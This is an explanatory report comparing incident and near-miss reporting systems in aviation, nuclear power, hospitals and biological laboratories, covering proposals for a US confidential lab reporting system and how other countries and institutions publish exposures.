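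These ratios are useful only if near misses and accidents have the same causes, and the chapter gives reasons to doubt that they do. In a study of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways, a researcher named Wright compared near misses, such as a train sliding past a platform, with unsafe acts, such as a driver performing a brake test incorrectly. Technical faults made up 21% of the causes of near misses but only 1% of the causes of unsafe acts. Management and organizational problems made up 30% and 54%, respectively. Studying only the near misses would therefore have understated management's role in the unsafe acts. However, Wright did not compare either group with accidents, and preliminary data from the Dutch chemical industry supported the view that near misses and accidents share causes. The United and TWA flights certainly did. Although a single near miss can give an exact warning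 of an accident, a collection of them may be a poor guide to which accidents are most likely.

### Why "no-blame" is the wrong name

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives pilots less protection than the term "no-blame" implies. The FAA can still find a pilot who files a report at fault and record the violation. It can also penalize a pilot who acted deliberately, proved incompetent, had a recent violation or filed too late. NASA's term, "non-punitive," is more accurate but still too broad.

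Most of these rules are better described as a just culture, which spares honest mistakes but not reckless or deliberate acts. That distinction also answers the complaint that no-blame reporting lets dangerous people off. The threat of punishment might deter a pilot who chooses to ignore altitude clearances to save time. The waiver excludes that pilot but covers the captain who set the wrong number. NASA's analysts can question a pilot without judging whether the pilot deserves a penalty. If the FAA opens a case, it makes that judgment from other evidence.

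The exclusion of accidents does not fit a just culture, which would judge people by their conduct. Suppose two captains set the same wrong altitude, and one passes safely beneath another aircraft while the other hits it. Only the first can have the waiver and confidentiality. The practical justification is that authorities will investigate a collision whether or not the captain reports it, so they don't need to offer immunity to learn of it. That reasoning is weaker for laboratory infections, which may never come to light unless the worker reports them.

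### How many report, and why

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By 1997 the annual total had reached 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and in 2019 it was 107,879. It fell to 65,656 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. The trade publication AIN (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025, a rate of about 132,000 a year. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

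NASA called the rise in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture," as AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported. The numbers do show that aviation workers still trust the system after half a century, but they are a poor measure of candor because they also depend on how much people fly, as 2020 showed, and how easy it is to file. Airlines, for example, can now electronically forward copies of reports from their own programs. A fall is just as hard to interpret. When the figures from a program for charter operators dropped in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation suggested that flying might have become safer or employees might have stopped taking part.

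Critics object that many pilots report only to gain immunity, and some certainly do. AOPA's column advises pilots on when to file a report so that it protects them, and NASA's anniversary newsletter urges readers, "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" Pilots, who have licenses to lose, sent 69% of the reports in February 2026. Reynard accepted that personal advantage was one of the two main motives for reporting, along with a wish to make flying safer.

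A captain who files for selfish reasons still gains nothing by making the report flattering, because the waiver depends on proof that a report was filed, and the FAA never sees the report's contents. But the captain gains nothing by making it thorough either, and some people probably write the minimum. Immunity may also distort the mix of reports, because pilots have the most reason to file when somebody else could have noticed the error, such as an altitude deviation that a controller can see on a screen. The system is most valuable for errors that only the pilot knows about, but pilots have the least reason to report those, so it relies more on their goodwill.

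The other main objection is that the reports are of little use to the regulator. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises government agencies, reviewed ASRS and found that FAA staff considered its data of limited use. Their reservations are understandable, since nobody has verified the reports and the FAA cannot trace them to a particular airline or crew. NASA's *ASRS* acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reported altitude errors does not prove that pilots are making more of them. Reporters' proposed remedies can also be shortsighted. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes a pilot who landed with the wheels up because noise-canceling headphones had masked the warning horn. The pilot recommended uncovering one ear during landing, which would help that pilot but leave the headphones unchanged.

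Defenders reply that the FAA has other sources for rates and trends, and that ASRS exists to explain why errors happen. A single report is enough to reveal a misleading chart, and the recipient of an alert can check the chart without knowing who reported it. NASA also says ASRS considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical stages of a flight.

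The record of use since then is mixed. From 2014 to 2023 the FAA requested more database searches from NASA than any other organization did, but only 58, about six a year. It may have done many more searches itself in the public database. Over the same decade ASRS received about 930,000 reports and issued about 1,550 alerts, or one for every 600 reports. This low ratio is not necessarily a failure, because many reports describe slips that no alert could fix or hazards that others have already reported. Reynard also argued that his staff could not call any report trivial, because one that looked unimportant might later help explain a larger problem.

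ASRS cannot make anyone act on an alert. In its first quarter it sent 130 alert bulletins and received responses about 108 of them. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS neither monitors nor demands corrective action, because people might stop reporting if they thought it was taking sides. The FAA, the airlines and the airports decide what to do with the information.

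## Proposals for a confidential reporting system for biological laboratories

In 2009, two years after the Texas A&M hearing, a federal task force chaired jointly by the departments of health and agriculture recommended an incident reporting system for American laboratories. According to GAO, the task force wanted reporting to be voluntary and non-punitive, and saw the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), with its immunity provisions, as a possible model. Two bills, H.R. 1225 in the House and S. 485 in the Senate, would have had the same two departments run such a system for all biological laboratories. Neither became law. Expert groups have made similar proposals since then, but the country still has no such system.

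### The 2010 design

Representative Michael Burgess, who had pointed to aviation at the hearing, and two other members of Congress asked GAO how a laboratory reporting system should work. GAO studied reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, and interviewed biosafety specialists.

In the design GAO published in 2010, anyone who works in a laboratory, including cleaners and security guards, could report a hazard, a near miss or a less serious accident. Workers could report voluntarily, online or by post, to either their laboratory's own system or an independent one. Recipients would keep the reporter's name confidential and remove identifying details before sharing the contents. A central body would then share the lessons with all laboratories. GAO left the choice of the agency in charge to Congress.

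GAO chose confidential over anonymous reports because the specialists wanted analysts to be able to question the sender. Workers would describe events in their own words because even many of the specialists had trouble imagining what anyone would report apart from an infection. A form with fixed categories would have put off people who did not know which one applied.

GAO wanted the system open to everyone because reports normally pass up through several levels of an organization, as the report of the St. Louis needlestick did. Someone at each level decides whether to pass the report on and retells it in their own way. GAO still wanted workers to tell their supervisors about a possible exposure so that they would get medical care, but it also wanted a second way to report that bypassed those levels.

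People in laboratories also often don't notice their accidents, a problem that aviation mostly lacks. A safety officer at a nuclear plant can run a radiation detector over a telephone and find out that someone broke the rules, but nobody can do that with microbes. Early studies could not trace as many as 80% of reported laboratory-acquired infections to a particular incident, and a more recent one found much the same. Even with confidentiality, people can't report accidents they didn't notice. GAO's answer was to collect reports of hazards as well. For example, laboratory workers once routinely drew liquids into a pipette by sucking on the end. Most of the time nothing happened, so somebody had to recognize that the habit itself was dangerous.

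### The system that already existed

Since 2002, laboratories that hold select agents have had to report any theft, loss or release to CDC or to the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service. By 2010 the two agencies were receiving about 130 reports a year from about 381 registered institutions. They had confirmed no thefts, one loss and eight releases.

According to the agriculture department, reports had risen more than tenfold after the agencies published guidance in 2008 with examples of what to report. Confirmed releases had hardly increased, so CDC thought that laboratories were reporting better rather than having more accidents. Reports rose even though the agencies had offered no immunity. Clearer definitions may have been enough to get institutions like Texas A&M to report, since it had claimed to misunderstand the word "exposure." But Texas A&M also paid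 its million-dollar fine in 2008, and other universities may have started reporting because they feared being fined too.

GAO thought the system could collect more information. The regulations covered releases that exposed a worker or got past the primary barriers, such as a biosafety cabinet. The guidance added any incident that led to medical monitoring or preventive treatment. A laboratory therefore had to be fairly sure that something had happened before it had a duty to report, and it had no duty to report hazards. An institution that reported its own violation had no immunity and could lose its registration, face a penalty of up to $500,000 (up to $250,000 for an individual) or be prosecuted.

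GAO recommended that the agencies consider three changes:

- They should lower the threshold, perhaps by inviting voluntary reports of lesser events.
- They should offer limited immunity.
- They should share lessons with laboratories abroad, find out which laboratories were reporting too little, and evaluate whether the system worked.

### Why the health department objected

The Department of Health and Human Services, to which both CDC and NIH belong, rejected the first two recommendations and half of the third. It said the existing threshold produced enough information without burdening laboratories, and that inspections covered the rest. GAO replied that the department's staff had complained of a lack of data when they updated the national biosafety guidelines.

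The department said that it had no legal authority to offer immunity and knew of no analysis showing that immunity would encourage reporting. GAO replied that the law sets only maximum fines, so the department could fine an institution less if it had reported properly. As evidence that immunity encourages reporting, GAO cited the literature and the experience of other industries. This was a weaker answer, because the early history of ASRS suggests that who receives the reports matters more than immunity.

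The department preferred an anonymous hotline, which it had opened in April 2010 for anyone with concerns about select agents. The hotline belonged to its Office of Inspector General, which had settled with Texas A&M for $1 million. A worker might use it to accuse a careless laboratory, but it seems unlikely that anyone would use it to admit a mistake.

The agriculture department formally accepted all three recommendations, but its letter raised many of the same objections. The department also argued that laboratory infections were rare, since the 14 meningitis cases had occurred over 15 years and around the world. Nobody had reported those cases until CDC asked for them, so they give little indication of how many others there were.

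The health department doubted the national system as well. NIH argued that its own incident reports and those on select agents probably contained enough data, but that the government had never analyzed them together. It expected a system that accepted free-form accounts from anyone to fill up with duplicate and unintelligible reports that could not support statistics. It also feared that laboratory staff would think all reporting had become voluntary, or that a voluntary report replaced the compulsory one. CDC officials worried that people with too much discretion over what to report would leave out the serious events.

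GAO said it had found no sign of this in industries that use both kinds of system. A NASA expert told GAO that rigid forms save analysts work but sacrifice most of the quality of the data, because they make the reporter do the analysis. NIH was right that such reports would be poor material for statistics, but the same is true of ASRS reports, which are still useful for explaining errors. Pooling the existing data was sensible and probably cheap, but it would still have left out near misses below either threshold and anything involving an unmodified virus that is not a select agent.

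The department's best objection was that nobody had compared the system with other ways to spend the money on biosafety. GAO acknowledged that it had not examined whether laboratories needed a national system. The task force had already assumed that they did, the bills were written on the same assumption, and GAO had agreed only to work out the design.

### Three accidents and a pause in research

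In 2014 federal laboratories had several embarrassing accidents. CDC staff tried to kill anthrax bacteria with a method nobody had validated for that purpose, then moved the samples to a laboratory with less protection. The mistake exposed 75 employees, though none fell ill. Another CDC laboratory contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a dangerous one and sent it to the agriculture department. At NIH, workers clearing out a cold room found a cardboard box from 1954 containing vials of smallpox, two of which still held live virus.

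The White House ordered two reviews, which made 33 recommendations. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) traces what became of them. In its December 2014 report, the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel revived the idea of a non-punitive system modeled on ASRS. This version was narrower than the 2010 design because it covered only work with select agents. Laboratories would report incidents and near misses voluntarily and anonymously, and learn from one another's mistakes.

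By 2022 the government had ignored six of the 33 recommendations and only partly carried out another 11. It had never created the confidential reporting system, which was meant to help laboratories learn from accidents. After 2014 it did start publishing an annual report on select agent incidents, which gave the public a little more information and counted 193 reports of releases in 2018. Haines and Gronvall worry that such a figure alarms people who do not know what it includes. A vial that breaks on the floor of a level 3 laboratory counts as a release even if everyone in the room is wearing the right protection.

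In the same year the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to estimate the risks. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the estimate, concluded that human error was the main source of risk (*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, 2017). In their model, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For everything else they borrowed rates from other industries, mostly aerospace and nuclear power. They could therefore rank experiments by risk but couldn't estimate the absolute risk of any of them.

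They and others urged the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on such research, to recommend a national database of laboratory incidents and near misses. The board recommended one in 2016, but the White House guidance that followed in January 2017 did not include it.

Ritterson and Casagrande then made their own case for a no-fault national system like aviation's, which would also record near misses, meaning events that required a response but had no consequences. They acknowledged that institutions might not cooperate. Universities had said they feared what outsiders would do with the information, and Ritterson and Casagrande cite Young's series in *USA Today* as an example. Institutions also lacked a common definition of a reportable incident, so an institution that reported conscientiously would look more dangerous than one that did not.

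To overcome this, the two suggested that scientists first identify what discourages reporting and then agree on a definition, as biologists had drawn up their own rules for genetic engineering at the 1975 Asilomar conference. They did not say who would receive the reports or what would stop a journalist from requesting them. The FAA's failed program suggests that a common definition would achieve little until someone settled those points.

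### Just culture and the problem of negligence

The idea gained new supporters after the COVID-19 pandemic. *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025), which came partly from Texas A&M, gives the fullest recent version. It cites Gillum, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Opportunities for Effective Biosafety and Biosecurity Governance*, among the experts who had already discussed or recommended non-punitive reporting.

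Its main concern is a small class of research that could start a pandemic or help someone make a weapon. Incident reporting is one part of a broader oversight scheme based on just culture. The regulator would treat most violations as problems to fix, starting with help and advice. It would impose fines and other penalties if an institution refused to comply, delayed or kept repeating the violation, and would punish deliberate or reckless conduct at once. Laboratories could ask the government for advice and would have legal protection if they followed it.

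Under this scheme, individuals and institutions could report biosafety and biosecurity incidents to a national system without punishment, and anonymously as long as someone could authenticate the report. Many reports would lead to an immediate visit or other follow-up to correct the problem. The system would need safeguards against false accusations, which a rival or an opponent of the research might use to shut a laboratory down. Snyder and colleagues also want institutions to publish information about incidents.

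Follow-up would fix a weakness of ASRS, which cannot make anyone act on an alert. But the recipient of the reports would have to know which laboratory to correct and have some power over it, so a researcher may find that recipient harder to trust than NASA.

The proposal's exclusions may be a bigger obstacle, because a report gives no protection in cases of negligence or deliberate misconduct. Pilots get more protection, since the FAA usually cannot use their reports against them even for deliberate violations. Negligence is also hard to judge in advance. The St. Louis student who told no one about her needlestick for days might have wondered whether the delay was negligent, and she would have had to decide whether to report before anyone could tell her.

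### A working system in Berlin

Individual laboratories can set up their own reporting systems without waiting for Congress. The Department of Experimental Neurology at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, set one up for its roughly 100 students, researchers and technicians. It first posted printed error forms in all its laboratories but got few back. Staff explained that they feared punishment and that the forms did not guarantee anonymity.

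The department replaced the forms in early 2014 with an online system called LabCIRS, which Dirnagl, Przesdzing and colleagues (2016) describe in *A Laboratory Critical Incident and Error Reporting System for Experimental Biomedicine*. Anyone on the department's network can describe an incident without giving a name. A reviewer gets an e-mail, rates the risk and decides who should deal with it. Once a month a group of scientists, technicians and students discusses the reports and agrees on how to keep the incidents from happening again, for example by color-coding the bottles if somebody has confused two faintly labeled chemicals. The whole department then hears about it at a weekly meeting and by e-mail.

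Staff have sent in one or two reports a month, and each takes about 40 minutes to analyze, discuss and communicate. Every report has led to some preventive measure. At first, about half the senders ticked a box that kept their report within the quality management team. By mid-2016, every sender had let the team share an edited version for more than a year, which suggests that staff had come to trust the system. In an anonymous survey, about half of the users who answered had reported something, and most of these were technicians or laboratory managers.

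The contrast with the paper forms supports the view that people report more when nobody can identify them, although the online system was also easier to use and came with regular feedback. Anonymity may also be less of a drawback in a single department than it would be nationally, because the reviewers know the equipment and procedures and have less need to ask the sender questions.

LabCIRS provides less evidence about dangerous pathogens, because the department that uses it studies strokes. Its reports include lost data and mixed-up animals as well as injuries from sharp instruments. Dirnagl and colleagues, who built the system, are convinced that it made the laboratory safer but concede that they cannot measure the effect. They also say that errors are frequent in laboratories like theirs, so with one or two reports a month from 100 people, most errors probably go unreported.

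### Why nobody built the national version

No existing agency had the authority to run a national reporting system for every laboratory. GAO could send its recommendations on select agents to the agencies that regulate them, but it had to send its design for a national system to Congress. The health department pointed out that it would need new powers and funding to do more.

No one knows how many laboratories there are. GAO wanted to start by assessing attitudes to safety in different kinds of laboratory, but it could not see how anyone would do that for an unknown population. The operator of a national system would also struggle to identify the laboratories that never reported. Ritterson and Casagrande point out that the government and a handful of companies do most of the research on dangerous pathogens, so a system could start with the largest institutions. That would be easier to set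 up, but it might well have missed the meningitis cases, because ordinary diagnostic laboratories also handle the bacterium responsible.

Funding a reporting system seems to depend more on the government's priorities than on whether it can afford one. Ritterson and Casagrande suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and incident tracking together, about a thousandth of the budget of the NIH institute that funds most infectious disease research. They compared this with the roughly $1 billion a year the government spends on two transport safety agencies. Neither figure is an estimate of what a reporting system would cost, and GAO did not provide one.

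Political attention has also been brief. The 2014 accidents and the news coverage led to two expert reviews within about 15 months, but Haines and Gronvall found that much of the effort was later lost or forgotten. Outside exposure seems to have helped get the proposal onto the agenda, but it also made institutions reluctant to take part.

Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, would settle who owns the reporting system by creating a single agency for the whole field. They expect resistance from people who dislike new agencies and from groups that would rather stay unregulated. They also warn that Congress might rush through a less careful law after a bad accident. According to *The Biosafety Research Road Map* (2023), Canada, the United Kingdom and several European Union members have formal reporting systems,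 but most jurisdictions do not require laboratories to report infections.

### Since the 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which promised to end dangerous gain-of-function research. It directs agencies to add conditions to research grants. An institution that violates them can immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life science grants for up to five years. The government may also hold an institution responsible for a violation by one of its researchers. The order calls for a public record of the dangerous gain-of-function research that institutions conduct, but this record would not show their accidents.

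The order therefore makes the consequences of disclosure more serious without protecting those who disclose. A researcher who reports an accident might reveal that the experiment broke the rules, and the whole university could be penalized. Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, criticizes both the order and a proposed law on high-risk research as rigid and reactive. He thinks they focus on federally funded projects at the proposal stage, although the risks keep changing after work begins. He argues in *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (2025) that the policy will work only if the government also invests in practical help for institutions, including shared incident reporting systems.

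*Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) draws on surveys and on a March 2026 meeting of biosafety professionals. Gillum and Vogel found that reporting systems often fail to capture near misses and that laboratories still have few ways to learn from each other's accidents. Concern about reputation, funding and political attention can lead researchers to withhold information or to consult the biosafety office late. Gillum and Vogel propose standard templates for describing incidents and near misses, short case studies and more exchange between colleagues, which are modest measures compared with earlier proposals.

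They also report a problem that most earlier proposals had hardly considered. Biosafety professionals said that they too soften, delay or withhold their concerns, because speaking up can damage their standing with their employer. These professionals usually receive workers' reports and pass them on, so protecting only the worker who had the accident would leave the person who passes on the report unprotected. The outside channel that GAO designed in 2010 would have been open to biosafety officers as well.

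## The case for publishing accidents and protecting near-miss reports

Most plans for a laboratory reporting system follow aviation's ASRS and cover near misses more fully than serious accidents. In November 1999, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, proposed a separate system for each in American hospitals. Under its report on medical errors, *To Err Is Human* (2000), hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries, and the public would see the findings. Near misses would go to voluntary, confidential systems.

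### Why hospitals should treat the two differently

A hospital would send its state government a standardized report on events such as a death in childbirth or a serious injury from a new device. The state could investigate and impose penalties. The institute thought the public had a right to know about unsafe conditions, so it wrote that hospitals' requests for confidentiality "seem inappropriate in this context." It also expected the threat of penalties and exposure to make hospitals more careful. Every hospital would have to spend something on safety, so careless ones would gain less of an advantage by skimping on it.

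A near miss leaves the hospital with no injured patient to answer to. Reporting it is useful because hospitals can learn from it, especially when analysts combine reports from many hospitals and spot an error too rare for any one of them to recognize as a pattern. The institute therefore wanted the law to keep such reports out of lawsuits. It saw no conflict in principle between accountability and learning, but thought a single system would struggle to serve both.

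The institute had little evidence that the mandatory half of its proposal would work. At least a third of states already required hospitals to report some kinds of harm, but few looked for trends, mostly because they lacked money and usable data. The states also published little. Florida could not release anything that identified a hospital, and some other states posted information only after taking official action. Colorado's program received 17 reports in its first two years, but more than 1,000 ten years later.

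Congress later adopted the institute's proposal for confidential reporting. According to GAO, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports that hospitals submit voluntarily, and anyone who discloses them can be fined. The act did not create a nationwide duty to report, which the institute had put first in its recommendations.

### Aviation investigates its accidents in public

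The institute compared its mandatory half to the work of the National Transportation Safety Board, founded in 1967, nine years before ASRS. The board investigates accidents, meaning events that kill or seriously injure someone or substantially damage an aircraft. It publishes its findings and names the airline. According to GAO, ASRS does not accept reports of serious accidents because the board already covers them. After its public investigation of the 1974 TWA crash, the board joined the FAA and the industry in suggesting the voluntary reporting system that became ASRS.

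ASRS therefore doesn't prove that confidentiality alone makes an industry safer, because aviation also gives the public a full account of crashes. The public can more easily accept that a captain's altitude error stays confidential if it knows it will get that account. The safety board does not regulate airlines, so it can criticize the FAA's rules as well as a pilot's decisions. American laboratories have no equivalent, and the agencies that receive reports of select agent releases also regulate the laboratories involved. A laboratory system that copied only ASRS would protect reports of small events but would still have no independent body to explain serious accidents to the public.

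### Canada's duty to report exposures

Canada's national reporting system for laboratories does not divide events by whether they caused harm. Laboratories that work with human pathogens need a license from the Public Health Agency of Canada and must report incidents to it. Since December 2015 the reports have gone to a system called Laboratory Incident Notification Canada. An exposure incident is any contact with infectious material or a toxin, or close proximity to it, that may make someone ill, so a needlestick can count even if the worker stays healthy. Laboratories must also report lost samples, inadvertent releases and the discovery of a pathogen they are not licensed to possess.

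The agency's own staff analyzed the results in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024). They counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022 and excluded 101, often because the incident was not covered by the law. That left 361 exposure incidents, 355 incidents without exposure, and 111 other notices, such as plans to alter a laboratory. Of the 781 people exposed, 25 had a confirmed or suspected infection, and three others had antibodies that suggested infection.

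Laboratories could choose more than one type and more than one cause for each exposure incident. The table ranks types and causes separately, as shares of all the choices made.

| Type of exposure incident | Share | Root cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needles and other sharps | 23% | Standard operating procedures | 24% |
| Procedure | 23% | Human factors | 21% |
| Protective equipment | 13% | Equipment | 13% |
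| Other | 12% | Management and oversight | 11% |
| Spill | 10% | Training | 11% |
| Animals | 6% | Communication | 10% |
| Laboratory equipment | 5% | Other | 9% |
| Loss of containment | 5% | | |
| Unknown | 4% | | |

Canada licenses its laboratories, so it can also calculate an incident rate, which the United States lacks. Exposure incidents rose from 5.15 per 100 licenses in 2016 to 9.44 in 2018, then fell to 3.72 in 2022. It is unclear from these figures whether laboratories became safer after 2018 or reported a smaller share of their incidents.

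The wording of the form also seems to matter. Human factors, such as departing from a procedure or giving staff too little time to work safely, rose from 9% of the causes cited in 2016 to 24% in 2022. The largest increase came in 2018, when the agency added specific examples to the form. Balbontin and colleagues suggest that the examples helped people recognize their own part in an incident.

Canada's experience complicates the Institute of Medicine's assumption that minor events belong in a voluntary system. Laboratories rated 84% of their exposure incidents as negligible or minor, but reported them because the law required it. The regulator's approach to enforcement may also have encouraged reporting. According to Snyder and colleagues, it normally works with a laboratory to correct a problem and turns to enforcement if that fails, though it can start with enforcement in some cases. One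 institution reported a theft when a student had only threatened to steal a biological agent. But laboratories rate the severity of their own incidents, and nobody knows how many they don't report.

The public learns less from this system than it would under the third position. The agency publishes yearly reports that break exposures down by sector, activity, pathogen and cause. A resident can learn from them how often Canadian laboratories have exposures, but not whether a nearby laboratory had one.

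### A public list in Galveston

The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) in Galveston, which has some of North America's few level 4 laboratories, voluntarily publishes an online list of potential exposures in its research laboratories since 2002. The list reached 69 incidents when the university added three from 2024, according to Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases* (2025).

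One of the three occurred on August 13, 2024, in a level 4 laboratory. A worker had just handled a guinea pig infected with Chapare virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever with no specific treatment. The worker disinfected their gloves and uncapped a new needle, which pierced the gloves and a finger. The disinfectant had not had enough time to work, so the clean needle could have carried virus from the glove into the finger. Officials considered infection very unlikely and told the worker to watch for symptoms. Nobody fell ill. The university then sent advice on uncapping needles to laboratories across the campus.

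The university published this even though a confidential system would have treated it as a near miss. Snyder and colleagues, who favor non-punitive reporting, call the list an excellent example of public transparency. UTMB says no incident or exposure led to illness in the first 15 years of its Galveston National Laboratory.

It's unclear how the list affects what workers report, since no before-and-after comparison or staff survey seems to exist. Reports have continued for more than two decades despite publication, at an average of about three a year. That average could reflect careful work, a narrow definition of an incident, or underreporting. It is not obviously low, since holders of Canada's 1,048 licenses reported only 39 exposure incidents in 2022. Galveston is a large campus and the definitions differ, but the comparison gives some reason to suspect that Canadian laboratories underreport.

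Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Q3 2025* (2025) lists potential exposures and marks whether each one had to be reported to an outside agency. It leaves out events that university officials decide involved no potential exposure. On July 17, 2025, a PhD student cut a finger with a blade that had been in contact with a monkey's brain, a potential exposure to herpes B virus. The university reported this to the city's public health commission. Five days later, a mouse that carried no hazardous agent bit an employee who was learning to handle mice, and the university did not have to report it. Because the summary includes both incidents, readers can judge how the university decides which ones to report to an outside agency.

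The list gives "lack of experience" as the root cause of both injuries, and training as the remedy. That may be accurate, but it does little to explain why an inexperienced student was using the blade on potentially infectious tissue. An institution writing for the public has a reason to prefer a cause that does not implicate its supervisors.

### Two bodies for nuclear power

The American nuclear industry has both a public regulator and a confidential reporting system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, regulates reactors and can penalize their operators. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects safety lessons from the plants and shares them in confidence.

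Workers can report any concern to their own plant, and they do so about 400,000 times a year, according to an estimate GAO got from an INPO liaison. Managers and specialists at each plant review the reports, deal with most of them there, and pass 3,000 to 4,000 a year, or about 1%, to INPO. A report should go to INPO if an event caused an unexpected change in conditions, or could have done so under slightly different circumstances. INPO then classifies the reports and alerts other plants.

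INPO's confidentiality protects companies more than workers. A worker who reports a mistake has no confidentiality within the plant, although the plant removes the worker's name before sending the report on. INPO hides the plant's identity from outsiders. NRC staff can read INPO's reports but not take copies, and a federal court has allowed the NRC to keep the reports it does hold from being released to the public.

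Because the plants decide what to forward, INPO's inspectors compare a plant's internal log with the reports INPO received and discuss any missing ones with the managers. INPO also gives each plant a safety score from 1 to 5, based partly on how well its reporting works. The score stays confidential but can affect insurance premiums and how much attention the NRC gives the plant.

None of this prevented one of the industry's most serious near misses. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have a pineapple-sized hole in its reactor vessel head, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. Corrosion from a leak had eaten the hole, and an investigation found that a weak safety culture had contributed. INPO had assumed that plants understood their own safety culture and had let them assess it themselves. Afterwards, it recommended regular assessments. Davis-Besse stayed shut until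 2004, partly because the NRC was also worried about the plant's safety culture.

Davis-Besse shows the limits of INPO's check, since comparing logs cannot reveal a problem that nobody logged or understood, though one failure does not show that the two bodies together work worse than either would alone. It also undermines the idea that only harmful events should be made public. The corrosion released no radiation, so by its outcome it was a near miss, yet few people living near the plant would have accepted keeping it confidential. GAO has a better standard, which is that mandatory reporting suits events with actual or potential links to injury or death. By that standard, a needlestick in a level 4 laboratory might deserve publication more than a mild infection that rarely spreads.

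### Who decides which side an event falls on

Potential harm is more open to dispute than a count of injuries. The institution involved usually judges it first, and has a reason to choose the category that brings less publicity. Wisconsin's judgment on the detached air hose and Texas A&M's narrow reading of "exposure" may both have been honest, but outsiders can't check such judgments if they never hear of the event.

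Written definitions do not always settle which incidents must be reported. According to an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a spill in a level 3 laboratory is not reportable under the select agent rules if the worker wore suitable protection, including a powered respirator, or if it happened inside a biosafety cabinet. The analysis describes this as more reasonable than the NIH requirement to report any spill of the recombinant material NIH covers. Haines and Gronvall, however, say the select agent program does count a spill among protected workers as a release. If specialists understand the same program differently, a graduate student can hardly be expected to know whether a spill must be reported. Hospitals have similar trouble. In a study cited by GAO, nurses counted giving a drug late as an error and pharmacists did not.

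Someone outside the institution therefore needs to see both the accidents and the near misses. If no outsider can inspect the confidential near-miss log, the institution effectively decides for itself what counts as an accident. INPO provides this outside check when it compares logs. Canada does so to some extent by collecting reports first and ruling some out later, including 88 exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022. Canada's approach detects over-reporting more easily than under-reporting.

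### When a near miss becomes an infection

Laboratory infections, like the one at Texas A&M, are often hard to identify and easy to conceal. The Institute of Medicine thought the opposite was true of serious harm in hospitals. After an inquiry from NIH, the University of Texas at Austin (2007) reviewed its records and found 13 incidents since 2000. In four of them, workers had received treatment for symptoms after exposure to *Shigella*, which causes dysentery. Sometimes the source of an infection never becomes clear. In one of the two most severe incidents in the Canadian data, investigators could not determine whether the worker caught the infection in the laboratory or in a local outbreak.

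Suppose a worker pricks a finger and files a confidential near-miss report, then develops a fever ten days later. If the report then loses its protection, other workers may wait to see whether they fall ill before reporting. That delay would be dangerous, because Balbontin and colleagues cite case studies in which early preventive treatment averted infections or made them milder. But if the infection stays confidential too, the public never hears of an accident it supposedly has a right to know about.

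One solution is to protect the original report but investigate the infection separately. The infection would create a new duty to notify the regulator, and investigators would establish the facts from medical records, laboratory logs and interviews. The report would stay out of any disciplinary case, much as the FAA must prove a pilot's violation without using the pilot's report to ASRS. The protection would be weaker in a small laboratory, but the worker would still have less reason to delay reporting.

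Another option is to draw the line at exposure instead of illness, as Canada and Galveston do. If the worker then falls ill, the event stays in the same category and the laboratory only has to update its report. But many more events become public. Canada's 361 exposure incidents included 25 confirmed or suspected infections, so publishing every exposure would mean publishing about 14 times as many incidents as publishing only infections. Most of the extra incidents would be mistakes that made nobody ill, the kind the Institute of Medicine wanted to protect. Canada makes this easier for laboratories by publishing statistics, while Galveston describes each of its incidents under its own name.

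## Does fear of exposure reduce reporting?

When incident reports fall, as they did in Canada after 2018, the count alone does not show whether laboratories have become safer or staff less willing to report incidents. If reports fall after a journalist exposes a laboratory, advocates of exposure can therefore attribute the drop to greater care, and advocates of confidentiality to staff keeping quiet.

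### Telling candor from danger

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, what share of them workers notice, and what share of those they report. Suppose a laboratory has 100 incidents in a year, and its workers notice 80 and report 40. Reports would fall to 20 if the number of incidents halved and the shares stayed the same, or if there were still 100 incidents but workers reported only 20 of the 80 they noticed.

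The most direct way to measure willingness to report is to ask workers in private about their accidents and then look for those accidents in the official records. This method misses accidents that workers forgot or never noticed, and its results depend on who agrees to answer. A similar method checks whether known infections appear in the scientific literature. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites an American study by Pike, who found that only 64% of the laboratory infections he knew of had been published.

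GAO suggests that an office with both inspection findings and incident reports can compare them to find sites that report too little. GAO also sees a sign of candor in the reports from American nuclear plants, where the total number grew over the years while the proportion of serious ones fell. Growing danger would more likely have increased the number of serious reports along with the rest.

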